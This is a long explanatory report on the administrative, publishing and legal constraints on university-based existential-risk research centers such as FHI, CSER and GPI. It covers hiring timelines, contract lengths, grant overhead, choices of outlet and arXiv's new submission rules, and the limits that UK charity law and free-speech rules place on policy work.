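Before researchers funded by a new gift can start work, the university has to open an account for the money, decide what each job should pay, advertise the jobs, interview candidates and perhaps sponsor a visa. Most of these steps take one to four weeks, but they usually happen one after another, and any of them can stall.

### From the funder's yes to the first day

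The times in the table are typical figures or targets, so real cases often take longer. The hiring times come mostly from the University of Bristol's *Timescales and costs* and the University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment*.

| Step | Typical time | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The research office reviews and signs the award | A few days to several months | Stops the university from agreeing to terms it can't meet |
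| Finance staff open an account | About a week | Keeps each funder's money separate, so auditors can trace it |
| The department writes a job description and personnel staff grade it | 2–4 weeks | Gives similar jobs similar pay, and confirms that the money exists |
| The university advertises the post | 2–4 weeks | Lets people the director doesn't know apply |
| A panel shortlists and interviews | 2–3 weeks | Makes several people judge the candidates |
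| The university issues a contract | 1 week | Settles pay, duties and the end date |
| The researcher gets a visa, if needed | 3–8 weeks | Confirms the right to work |
| The researcher works out a notice period | 1–3 months | Gives the old employer time to find a replacement |

Bristol's hiring steps, from planning to the end of the notice period, take about 12 to 24 weeks in total, not counting the award review or any visa. Researchers from many countries also need a security certificate to work on subjects with possible military uses, including AI and some biology, and getting one takes at least six weeks.

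The award review is the hardest step to predict. According to *Research Award Set Up*, from the University of Oxford's clinical neuroscience department, central staff must negotiate the funder's terms, make separate agreements with any collaborating institutions, and enter the budget before an award gets an account code. Imperial College London's *Roadshow JRO Grants post award* gives a target of five working days for opening the account, counted from approval.

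Internal approvals also slow hiring. Bangor University's *Recruitment & Selection Timeline* allows three to five working days for senior managers to approve a post, and another three to five for personnel and finance staff. They may need longer if the university has to consider existing staff who need a new job.

Some university rules stay in place after the reason for them has gone. Bristol's guide asks for a post to be advertised for 28 days if it might go to someone who needs a visa, but the UK government scrapped the national rule behind this at the end of 2020. A director who meets such a rule should ask whether it still applies.

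### Two CSER vacancies

The University of Cambridge advertised a CSER post, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), on 16 December 2025. Applications were due by 18 January, and interviews were planned for the week of 2 March. The latest start date was 1 September 2026, 37 weeks after the advertisement appeared. A later version postponed the application deadline and interviews by three weeks but kept the same latest start date.

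CSER planned to replace its director, Matthew Connelly, much faster when he was leaving for a post at Columbia. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) set an application deadline of 25 November 2024, with interviews in early December and a start date of 13 January 2025 or as soon as possible afterwards. That left seven weeks between the deadline and the earliest start date, compared with up to 29 weeks for the assistant professor.

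The university doesn't seem to need more time to fill more important jobs, since the director is the more senior of the two. But the director's post was initially for one year, could be part-time, and was open to secondment, in which an employer lends out someone who keeps their old job. A seconded director may not have to move either, while an assistant professor would probably have to resign and move. The assistant professor also teaches on a master's degree, and Cambridge's teaching year starts in October, so waiting until September sets the center back less than it seems.

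About 60% of the assistant professor's 37 weeks falls after the interviews. This suggests that a university can fill a temporary post quickly when it has to, and that much of the delay in longer searches comes from candidates' other commitments and the academic calendar. But these are only planned dates, and an assistant professor who was free could have started well before September.

### What slow administration cost FHI

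Carrick Flynn confirmed in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report that he was the FHI administrator who handled the 308 emails about one approved grant. He had a law degree from Yale and had first volunteered at FHI to do basic office work. FHI staff turned the episode into a joke unit of effort, the "Oxford".

One Oxford is about 10 hours of work if each email takes two minutes to read or write, 26 hours at five minutes, and 51 hours at ten. A center can manage 26 hours once, but if fifty grants, contracts and hires a year each took that long, they would take up about three-quarters of a full-time job. The delay may be a bigger problem than the work, since at ten emails per working day the exchange would have lasted six weeks.

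FHI coped partly by letting its administrators overwork. Sandberg quotes Bostrom recalling that Tanya Singh worked 21- or 22-hour days for weeks at a time. Flynn confirmed this and warned others not to copy it, because such sacrifices had damaged people's health, family lives and sometimes careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before becoming CSER's first executive director, thought the institute had praised people for working absurd hours when it should have fixed the problem. He also said the faculty was not the only cause of the workload.

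Ough reports that Oxford could not readily accept a Covid forecasting grant, a case that shows how delays can harm urgent work. By June 2020 Jan Kulveit's team had most of what it needed to predict second waves about three months ahead. A funder offered about $100,000, but Oxford could not find a way for the team to pay outside forecasters in time. The team then tried to take the money through a charity, but the funder could not pay a charity it hadn't vetted, and thought vetting one would cost too much for such a small grant.

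Oxford was therefore only part of the problem, and an outside nonprofit would have helped only if the funder had already approved it. The team could not wait for the paperwork, because a forecast of a second wave is useless once the wave has arrived. Nobody knows, however, whether governments would have acted on the forecasts.

FHI had to fit salaries into Oxford's pay structure, so more funding couldn't solve every hiring problem. CSER's assistant professorship pays £47,389 to £59,966. AI companies pay technical researchers several times as much, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has advertised jobs at up to £145,000. Pay scales matter less when a center hires philosophers, since most of their other offers come from universities with similar scales.

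### The case against short contracts

FHI extended only about 30% of its two- and three-year contracts. Sandberg thought this had the useful side effect of selecting people who loved the work rather than "careerists".

In the same forum discussion, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that mid-career academics would never give up a tenured job for a short contract, especially if they had families. He didn't think that declining to gamble with a career made someone a careerist, though he accepted short contracts for trying out untested junior researchers. Another commenter worried about the effect on staff's mental health and suggested that a new center might do better outside a university, where it could offer reasonable job security.

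Short contracts also mean more hiring, which universities do slowly. Suppose a center has 20 researchers on contracts averaging two and a half years. Eight contracts end each year, and if the center extends 30% of them, it has to replace five or six people. If each search takes eight months, the center will usually have three or four searches under way. Researchers lose time too, because someone on a two-year contract who needs eight months to find another job has to start looking after 16 months.

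FHI's policy made sense for recent graduates with strange ideas and no track record. For experienced people, a five-year contract with a serious review in the first year would be a better way to take a chance on them. It would require a funder willing to commit for that long and a director willing to tell someone at that review that the job isn't working out.

### How common these delays are

FHI might have been unlucky in its faculty, but other UK researchers report similar problems. Adam Tickell, a university vice-chancellor, led the UK government's 2022 *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy*. He found that a project can take 18 months to get from first idea to start, by which time it may be out of date and its staff may have left.

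Tickell blamed much of the delay on excessive caution in universities. Many would not start recruiting until everyone had signed the final agreement. They rewrote standard contracts and then negotiated at length over minor details. Universities that sent research contracts to a general legal department often reported longer delays than those with a specialist team. One health research funder had begun sending letters of intent so that universities could start preparing early, but very few felt able to rely on them.

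Progress since then has been uneven. The UK's *Government response to the Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (February 2024) reported that some leading universities let projects start early when they trust the funder, and that others were considering it. But funders' rules sometimes forbid work until all the partners have signed. In November 2025, five large funders launched a shared platform for checking universities' policies, according to Universities UK, which should reduce duplicate checks. In September 2026, the science minister, Chris McDonald, still thought the system placed too much administrative burden on researchers, according to University Alliance's *UA responds to Science Minister’s comments on the administrative burden* (2026).

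Funders can be slower than universities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, took a median of 195 days to process bids on topics that applicants chose themselves in 2025–26. It wants to reduce this to 90 days by 2031, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). A center that leaves its university would still face this wait, and may lose access to the money. Times Higher Education's *UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (2026) describes an open letter protesting that new organizations need three years of audited accounts before they can apply directly.

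American academics also report a heavy administrative burden. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and government agencies, more than 11,000 researchers with federal grants estimated that administration took up 44% of the time they spent on those grants. The figure had been 42% in both 2005 and 2012, despite repeated promises of reform. It includes time spent writing proposals and reports, and annoyed respondents may have exaggerated their estimates. An existential-risk center would rarely have to do some of this work, such as getting approval for animal experiments.

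### Overhead and the people who process the paperwork

The overhead a host charges on grants pays for many of the administrators a center depends on. US universities negotiate a rate with the federal government and charge it on top of a project's direct costs. A $1 million grant leaves $625,000 for research at a 60% rate and about $870,000 at 15%.

In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the largest US funder of medical research, announced a flat 15% rate for indirect costs, even on existing grants. Its average rate had been 27% to 28%, and some universities charged more than 60%. States and universities sued, a judge blocked the change, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. The agency had argued that universities accept much lower rates from private foundations. The Gates Foundation, for example, pays universities at most 10%. Universities reply that they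 can afford to accept those rates only because other income covers the remaining costs.

UKRI normally pays 80% of what a project costs, including overhead, and the university has to find the rest. Private donors often cover a smaller share, so a donation that looks generous to a center may cost its host money.

It also matters which office gets the overhead. If central administration keeps it, the faculty office has to process every new hire without extra staff. A shortage of administrators there was one reason FHI left much of its £13.3 million grant from 2018 unspent. Adding one, at £60,000 a year including pension and taxes, would have cost about 2% of the grant over five years. The faculty might have refused, and one administrator could not have overcome the hiring freeze the faculty imposed in 2020. A new center should still offer to pay for one, because the salary is small compared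 with the grant money that could go unspent.

### Which research can wait

Oxford's model recruitment timeline allows seven weeks from advertising a job to issuing a contract, but CSER's search for an assistant professor could take more than eight months. Leading AI companies now release several new models in eight months. Waiting the median time for a UKRI funding decision and then running a search as long as CSER's would take 15 months. By then, the models that were the most capable when a researcher proposed to study them would be long out of date.

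Delay does the most harm to work that is useful only for a short time, such as testing a particular AI model, advising on a bill before a vote, or forecasting an outbreak. It does much less harm to research on the ethics of human extinction, the history of nuclear near misses, or the frequency of large volcanic eruptions, because a paper on any of these will probably be almost as useful a year later.

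Much AI research falls in between. How governments should inspect AI companies will remain a question after any one model is obsolete, but the answer may depend on what the companies can currently build. A grant proposal on such a topic should name the question and leave the choice of models until the researcher starts.

A center can also do urgent work inside a slow university if it hires before it knows what the emergency will be, as FHI had done before Covid. This takes some researchers with broad skills and some money that isn't tied to a project, and both are hard to justify to a funder who wants a detailed plan.

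### What the checks protect

Skipping a check can be expensive. Birmingham City Council had paid women less than men for work of equal value. In 2023 it estimated that it owed up to £760 million as a result, which contributed to its effective bankruptcy. Universities grade jobs partly to avoid equal-pay claims like these. If a director pays a brilliant friend more than the scale allows, other staff could use that salary as a comparison in their own claims.

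Immigration checks also protect people outside the center. In 2012 the UK government revoked London Metropolitan University's licence to sponsor international students after finding serious failures in its checks, and more than 2,000 students faced finding another university or leaving the country. An employer's licence to sponsor overseas staff carries a similar risk. Administrators have good reason to be more cautious than the director, because a mistake in a visa rushed for the center's benefit could harm the whole university.

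Open advertising and outside panel members are especially important in existential-risk research because the field is small. Many candidates already know the director, the funder or both, often through effective altruism. Advertising a job for three weeks gives people outside that network time to apply, and an outside panel member can question the choice of someone the director already knows, such as a former intern.

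None of this justifies leaving a form in an inbox for three weeks. A center that wants faster treatment should ask the university to cut the time its requests spend waiting, rather than the time staff spend checking them.

### Saving time within the rules

The easiest way to save time is to start while the funder is still deciding. The center can write general job descriptions for its usual posts and ask personnel staff to grade them, which saves two to four weeks later. It can also ask the funder to accept a standard contract. UK universities have the Brunswick templates for agreements with each other and the Lambert templates for work with companies. A flexible start date helps too. The Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, lets projects start up to a year after the award letter, so a slow hiring search doesn't use up the grant.

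Once the funder says yes, a "trusted funder" policy lets the university open an account and start recruiting before the final paperwork arrives. Tickell recommended that every university adopt one. If the host hesitates, the center can offer to cover the cost of a failed search from its reserves, but the center shouldn't let anyone resign from another job until the money is secure. Some awards will still have to wait. For example, the University of Oxford's *Studentship Projects* rules out setting up an externally funded scholarship before the agreement is fully signed.

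Fixing the panel's dates in advance can shorten the search by a month. CSER allowed six weeks between the application deadline and the interviews, whereas Oxford's model timeline allows about two. *Recruiting to new posts and replacements of employees who have resigned*, from the University of Oxford's primary care department, tells staff to agree the recruitment dates before they post the vacancy. A center that expects several vacancies can advertise them together and keep a list of good candidates who narrowly missed out. For urgent work, it can take someone on secondment, as CSER was prepared to do for its director.

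The center should ask for written authority to approve small purchases within an agreed budget. Tickell recommended moving approvals to research managers closer to the work, and University of Cambridge policy already delegates responsibility for running a hiring search to the person leading it. Some universities can pay a supplement above the normal scale when they can show that a post is hard to fill, so it's worth collecting evidence of rival salaries before advertising the job.

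Finally, the center's administrator should record when each request goes to another office and when it comes back. A count of 308 emails proves that something is wrong, but not which step to fix. After six months of these records, the center can see where requests get stuck and take one specific delay to the head of the office responsible.

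## Deciding between journals, reports and forum posts

A center may wait longer for a new researcher's first journal article than it took to hire the researcher. In *The Publishing Delay in Scholarly Peer-Reviewed Journals*, Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon (2013) sampled about 2,700 papers and found that the average time from submission to publication was 9 months in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. A forum post is public within minutes. Existential-risk researchers write for both journals and forums, and they produce a lot of other grey literature, such as reports, working papers and preprints, which is published without journal peer review. The choice of outlet affects who checks a claim and whether its author can later get an academic job.

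### What each outlet does

A journal editor sends a paper to two or three anonymous specialists, who usually want changes before recommending it. The most selective philosophy journals accept roughly one submission in twenty. Authors may submit to only one journal at a time, so even a good paper can go through years of rejections.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and decide on submissions in about four months. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, asks reviewers whether a paper will bring "sufficient value to the community" and contribute new knowledge. An experiment on a language model can meet that test more easily than an argument about the long-term future.

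A working paper comes out in an institute's own series while its author prepares it for a journal. A preprint goes on a public server such as arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that it is a proper research paper on a suitable topic, but not whether it is correct.

Institutional reports carry the center's name and are usually written for officials. Sundaram and Mani, two CSER researchers, thank staff at the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council for supporting the drafting of *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Officials are probably more likely to use a report they helped with, but they can no longer judge it independently.

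Forum posts appear mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a site about rationality and AI. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped start in November 2006.

The times in the table are rough, and for journals they assume that the first one accepts the paper.

| Outlet | Time until public | Who checks it | Main readers | Value for an academic career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
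| Journal | 9–18 months | An editor and two or three specialists | Academics in one discipline | High |
| Conference | 4–8 months | Three or four reviewers | AI researchers, including those at companies | High in computer science, low in philosophy |
| Working paper | Weeks | Colleagues | Academics who follow the topic | Some, as a sign of articles to come |
| Preprint | Days, or weeks if moderators are busy | Moderators, for type and topic only | Researchers in fast-moving fields | Some in AI, little elsewhere |
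| Institutional report | 1–6 months | Colleagues and invited outsiders | Officials and journalists | Low, unless it leads to a policy change the university can claim |
| Forum post | Minutes | Anyone who comments | People already interested in the risk | Almost none, though some funders and nonprofits value it |

### What FHI and its faculty counted as output

The contrast Niel Bowerman drew between the faculty's well-cited papers and FHI's world-improving ideas was partly a disagreement about which of these outlets mattered.

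FHI could meet the faculty's standard when it needed the money. By July 2007 it had produced 40 journal papers, or two a month from a staff of four, presumably with some help from associates, and it was preparing another 32. Sandberg recalls that members felt strongly constrained to write "academically legible" papers. He also quotes a LessWrong commenter who worried that private donors might hold FHI's less relevant, grant-funded work against it.

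The pressure to publish eased later, and FHI's researchers never had to teach. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted to build an organization around brilliant people who would have as few distractions as possible.

The faculty's standard combined prestige with citations, but in this field highly cited work often appeared outside the top philosophy journals. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) identifies the field's most prominent works using citations and a database's relevance score. They are Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk", a 2008 book he co-edited on global catastrophic risks, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Three of these four works are books, and the 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which came out of the human enhancement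 movement and had little standing among philosophers.

This doesn't show that FHI was right to stop worrying about journals, because few researchers will write a *Superintelligence*. FHI also let most of its short contracts end. A junior philosopher who left after two years with ten admired memos and no articles would have struggled to get a university job, though an AI company might have hired them. A center that offers short contracts should give each researcher time to finish at least one paper that the next employer will recognize.

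The host university also needs some peer-reviewed papers. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) accepts reports and working papers, but its panels judge their rigor, so a faculty takes less risk by submitting work that specialists have already approved.

### GPI's working papers

GPI, in the same faculty, chose the opposite strategy. Its researchers submitted their papers to journals and also released them in a working-paper series, which included papers by outside scholars. Others could therefore discuss an argument long before it was formally published. Christian Tarsney's paper on whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions on the far future came out in the series in 2019 and in the journal *Synthese* in 2023. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for giving priority to the far future was a working paper in 2019 and became a book chapter in 2025, after philosophers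 had been citing and criticizing it for years.

The Global Priorities Institute's publication list shows how often the strategy worked. The first two philosophy headings, on future generations and on decision theory, contain 67 entries:

| Type of publication | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal articles, including two forthcoming | 38 | 57% |
| Working papers | 17 | 25% |
| Chapters and encyclopedia entries | 9 | 13% |
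| Technical reports | 3 | 4% |

Six of the articles are in *Noûs*, four in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, and two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Most philosophy departments would be proud of that record. Some of the articles argue against ideas that many of the field's donors hold. David Thorstad's paper in *Ethics*, for example, describes mistakes in the mathematics behind the case for reducing existential risk.

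But the strategy is slow. Eight of the 17 working papers date from 2022 or earlier, so they had gone at least two and a half years without journal publication when GPI closed in July 2025. Journals may have rejected them, their authors may have given up on them, or the list may be out of date. GPI's psychologists had less time. Of the 16 entries under their headings on catastrophic risk and on AI, only three list a journal, and 12 of the other 13 are from 2025. A center with fixed-term funding can therefore expect some of its last work to reach journals after it has closed, too late to count in the center's favor.

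### How large the field is and where it publishes

Researchers have tried to measure the whole literature, starting with a bibliography run from CSER. For *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues searched Scopus, a database mostly of journal articles, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers then used each publication's title and abstract to mark it as relevant or irrelevant. By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were marked relevant by at least one person.

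That number depends heavily on who assessed the publications. Two or more people assessed 5,961 of them. At least one assessor thought 1,722 of these were relevant, but two or more agreed on only 628. Assessors agreed much more easily on what to leave out. Agreement was highest for publications on biotechnology, and no better than average for those on war or ecosystem failure.

A machine-learning model selects likely candidates for the bibliography from new publications, and people check them before adding them. The site has posted monthly updates since June 2019, according to CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*.

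Jehn and colleagues used a broader database, OpenAlex, and a narrower search. In July 2024 they found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Some of these used "existential risk" in another sense, such as the danger a disease poses to a patient. The team grouped documents that cited the same works, dropped irrelevant groups, and kept 1,105 documents. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest topic, followed closely by climate change. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications.

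No journal covers the whole field, so a researcher who moves from volcanoes to AI has to persuade a new set of editors. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most, but *Futures* appears only among the works on the field's foundations, and *AI & Society* only among those on AI and on reasoning about risk. Jehn and colleagues recommend starting new conferences and perhaps new journals.

There is no good estimate of how much of the field is grey literature. Scopus leaves out most of it, and forum posts rarely get into academic databases. Jehn and colleagues also dropped documents that shared few references with the others, which probably excluded many short reports. Working papers and technical reports made up 30% of the GPI sample, even though GPI tried harder than most centers to publish in journals. The share is probably much higher at centers that write mainly for governments.

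### How reviewers treat unfamiliar work

Existential-risk researchers sometimes say that journals reject their work because it is strange. Studies in other fields suggest they are partly right. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 across all the sciences. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. About 11% of the papers made at least one new combination.

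Over the following 15 years or so, the most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations, but in the first few years they were less likely to be. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Short contracts therefore disadvantage novel work in much the same way as they do interdisciplinary work. The study covers only published papers, so it can't show how many novel ones journals rejected.

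An experiment with grant proposals comes closer to that question. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues describe how, at a leading medical school, they randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who scored 15 each without knowing who had written them. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers were also harder on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they noticed more problems.

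These were medical proposals, and a philosopher reading about human extinction may react differently. Low scores can also be deserved, since many new ideas are bad. But a center should expect its strangest papers to need more submissions than its conventional ones, and plan contracts around that.

### The argument over forum posts

Boudreau's result on expertise supports the critics of forum posts. If experts are hardest on work in their own field, a post about volcanoes that only philosophers and programmers read will probably be judged leniently. A volcanologist who could find the mistake is unlikely to see the post and has no professional reason to answer it. Many commenters also share the author's assumptions, and some share the author's funder. On both main forums, votes from users with high scores count for more, so established members have extra influence over what others read. Nobody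 has to correct a mistake, so a rough probability from a post can appear in a report years later as if someone had checked it.

Defenders of forum posts reply that journal review also misses many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent the papers to about 600 *BMJ* reviewers (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper.

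Open comment can also be tougher than journal review. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might overtake human researchers, was published online in April 2025. That June, a physicist posting as titotal went through the code and published a long critique of the model behind the forecast's dates. One of the model's growth curves reached infinity within a few years from almost any starting point. The forecasters replied publicly and revised some of their work. Few journal reviewers would have read the code, and most journals would still have been looking for reviewers in June. But many people had read the original dates by then.

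The number of comments on forum posts also varies widely. A famous author's post may get a hundred, while a newcomer's careful post gets two. Journals at least guarantee that someone reads the paper.

Some authors have combined the two methods. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The foundation solicited reviews of it, which he published in 2021. The reviewers included academic philosophers and AI safety researchers, and their own estimates of the probability ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Readers would not have seen that disagreement if a journal had simply accepted the paper, and it is probably the most useful thing they could learn about the estimate.

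In December 2024, Jehn and colleagues submitted their paper to *Earth System Dynamics*, a journal that posts submissions for public discussion while reviewers assess them. The paper was open for comment a week later, and the final version came out in July 2025. For research that outsiders can usefully criticize, this process lets a center share its work almost as quickly as it could with a preprint and still publish a journal article.

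### arXiv's new limits

Centers that work on AI rely heavily on arXiv. In *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Grove quotes an academic who thinks an arXiv paper can confer status by itself in computer science and AI. But AI tools have made papers much easier to write, and arXiv has tightened its rules several times since October 2025.

The first change affected review articles and position papers, which policy researchers often write. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section considers these papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. The section was getting hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media. Ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology are unaffected, The Decoder reports, but arXiv may extend the rule to other subjects. In 2018, researchers from FHI, CSER and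 other organizations posted a long report on arXiv about malicious uses of AI, which became one of the field's best-known publications. Moderators might now treat a report like that as a position paper and ask for proof of peer review.

A short proposal for dealing with a risk was already hard to place. According to *Moderating principles* (2022), which describes how the same section makes decisions, papers that sketch an idea without substantive results don't qualify, even if a workshop has published them.

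In January 2026 arXiv also stopped accepting an academic email address as a new author's only qualification, according to Gault (2026). New authors now need an endorsement from an established author. The change removes a small advantage that university centers had over independent institutes. Since May, authors who submit careless AI-generated work have risked a one-year ban.

The latest rule, from 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls it a stopgap. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count toward the limit. She objects that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science gets recorded each month.

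Few existential-risk researchers write more than two papers a month, so arXiv's submission limit should rarely stop them. It applies to the person who submits, not to every author, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes. A center whose 20 researchers upload their own papers can therefore submit 40 a month, but only two if one administrator uploads everything. Delays may matter more. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks because a few authors send in so many poor ones. The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far, since arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

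Other servers can stop accepting papers on a topic. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025, including "theories about the future of AI". The pause lasted about three months, according to SocArXiv's director, Cohen (2026). A center that had planned to post an urgent paper there during the pause would have had to find another server.

A center's own website is a poor place to archive its reports. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, a landing page replaced its site, and Sandberg's history of the institute cites Internet Archive copies of some of its early records. Zenodo, a repository for papers from any field, gives each one a permanent identifier. Uploading each report there takes a few minutes and keeps it available if the center loses its host university.

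### Choosing by type of claim

A good rule is to publish a claim where people who could show it is wrong will see it before anyone acts on it. For most claims, this means using two outlets, one after the other.

| Type of claim | First outlet | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A moral or conceptual argument | Working paper | A philosophy journal |
| An experiment on an AI system | Preprint with code and data | A machine learning conference |
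| A finding about volcanoes, viruses or the climate | A preprint, if the discipline uses them | A journal in that discipline, before any report relies on the finding |
| A forecast or probability estimate | Forum post with the full model | Reviews from paid outside experts, published alongside it |
| A policy recommendation | Institutional report | A meeting with the officials who could carry it out |
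| An early idea | Forum post | Whichever outlet suits the claim it becomes |

Many projects contain more than one type of claim. Suppose a center wants governments to store food in case a nuclear war blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Its estimate of how much food the world would lose should go to a journal for review by climate and crop scientists, because a government could spend billions based on it. The recommendation can go in a report, since officials will know better than a journal's reviewers whether a ministry could run the stores. If the government must decide before the journal does, the report should state plainly that nobody outside the center has checked the estimate.

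Details that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen shouldn't go in any of these outlets. A forum post is the riskiest place for them, because nobody has to approve it first and readers can copy it before the author reconsiders.

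## Doing policy work within charity law and university neutrality

A center that wants governments to store food in case of nuclear war could do four things, which people often confuse:

- **Publish evidence:** a paper estimates the lost harvests.
- **Recommend a policy:** a report advises the government to build up food stores.
- **Lobby for a law:** researchers ask legislators to vote for a bill that would require the stores.
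- **Support a party or candidate:** the center tells people to vote for whoever promised the stores.

Most universities and research nonprofits are charities, and charity law limits what they do as organizations much more than what their staff do as citizens. The table shows the usual rules in England and Wales and in the United States.

| Activity | Researcher at a university | University as a body | Independent charity |
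| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing evidence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recommending a policy | Allowed | Allowed if it serves education or research, but the university's own neutrality policy may rule it out | Allowed if it serves the charity's purposes |
| Lobbying for a law | Allowed in a personal capacity, while lobbying on paid time falls under the university's limits | Allowed within limits, and usually about the university's own affairs, such as research funding | Allowed within limits |
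| Supporting a party or candidate | Only in a personal capacity | Banned | Banned |

A university center doesn't have its own column because it normally isn't a legal entity separate from its host. Anything it publishes as a center, rather than under its researchers' names, may count as a statement by the university.

### Charities in England and Wales

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* distinguishes campaigning from political activity. Campaigning means raising awareness, changing public attitudes or getting people to obey existing laws. Political activity means trying to change or preserve a law, or a public body's policy, in the UK or abroad. This covers a charity's report recommending food stockpiles as well as its lobbying for a bill. A charity can engage in campaigning or political activity if doing so supports its purposes, but it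 can't exist for a political purpose.

The Commission would refuse to register an organization founded to oppose a new airport runway, for example, but would accept an environmental charity that opposed the runway as part of wider work. By the same reasoning, a group founded only to campaign for a ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) could not be a charity, but a charity that studies and reduces the dangers of AI could campaign for one. It could even spend all its money on the campaign for a while, if its trustees had good reason to think this was the best use of it.

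Research charities need to be careful with policy work because charity law doesn't treat one-sided material as education. In 2018 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, published a plan for British trade after Brexit. The Charity Commission thought the report too unbalanced for an educational charity and gave the institute an official warning in February 2019, but withdrew it later that year. A report that recommends stockpiling food is safer if it also explains why a government might reasonably spend the money on something else.

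Pressing a private company doesn't count as political activity. Asking an AI company to delay a model is campaigning, while asking the government to order the delay is political activity. In both cases, the charity's material can be emotive but must be accurate and have a legitimate evidence base. These requirements are awkward for a charity whose main claims are rough probabilities. A poster giving a 10% chance of human extinction should at least attribute the estimate.

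Charities have to take more care between the announcement of an election and polling day. Under the Charity Commission's *Charities, Elections and Referendums*, a charity can set out each party's policy on food stores, but it can't explicitly compare its own views with theirs or suggest how to vote. If a party asks to mention the charity in its manifesto, the charity must refuse. Staff can help a candidate in their own time, but anyone who runs the charity's campaigns should tell the trustees if they stand for office.

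Electoral law is separate and can apply for longer. For a general election, the limits on campaign spending cover the twelve months before polling day. A charity whose material could show voters which candidates back its policies may have to register with the Electoral Commission, depending on how much it spends. Charities can still campaign within these rules. Before the Welsh and local elections of May 2026, the Charity Commission's *Charities and campaigning* (2026) repeated that the regulator would support their right to do so.

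### English universities and the speech of their staff

More than 100 universities and colleges are exempt charities, according to the Charity Commission's *Educational charities must behave charitably* (2019). They must obey charity law, but their main regulator is the Office for Students (OfS). The OfS's *Exempt charities* explains that the OfS can't investigate breaches of charity law itself, and that the Commission can open a formal inquiry into one of these universities only if the OfS asks. An independent think tank that publishes a one-sided report is therefore probably more likely to hear from the Commission than a university center is.

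English universities must also take "reasonably practicable" steps to secure lawful speech by staff, students and visiting speakers. Academic staff must be free to question received wisdom and express unpopular opinions without risking their jobs or promotion. These duties come from the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, and the main ones took effect on 1 August 2025.

The Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 24* (2025, revised August 2026) gives universities little room to restrain a researcher who embarrasses them. A university's values, its reputation and the views of donors or governments are likely to be irrelevant when it decides which steps to secure free speech are practicable. It can require staff to make clear on social media that their views are their own, but a rule against posts that are "unnecessarily critical" of the university would probably break the law.

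Staff in operations and outreach have free-speech protection too, although the Act's definition of academic freedom covers only academic staff. Universities also shouldn't, where reasonably practicable, deny anyone reappointment for expressing a lawful view. This protection matters at centers where most people are on short contracts, but it may be hard to enforce. A university can still let a contract end because the grant has run out, and a researcher would need evidence that this wasn't the real reason.

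Since 1 September 2026, staff, applicants for academic jobs and visiting speakers have been able to complain for free to the Office for Students (OfS). The university first gets 90 days to investigate. The regulator then expects to finish most reviews within six months, and can recommend, for example, that a university reinstate a research program, according to the OfS's *OfS publishes rules and updates guidance ahead of freedom of speech complaints*. A researcher on a two-year contract could spend nine months of it waiting for an answer. The government dropped an earlier plan to let people sue.

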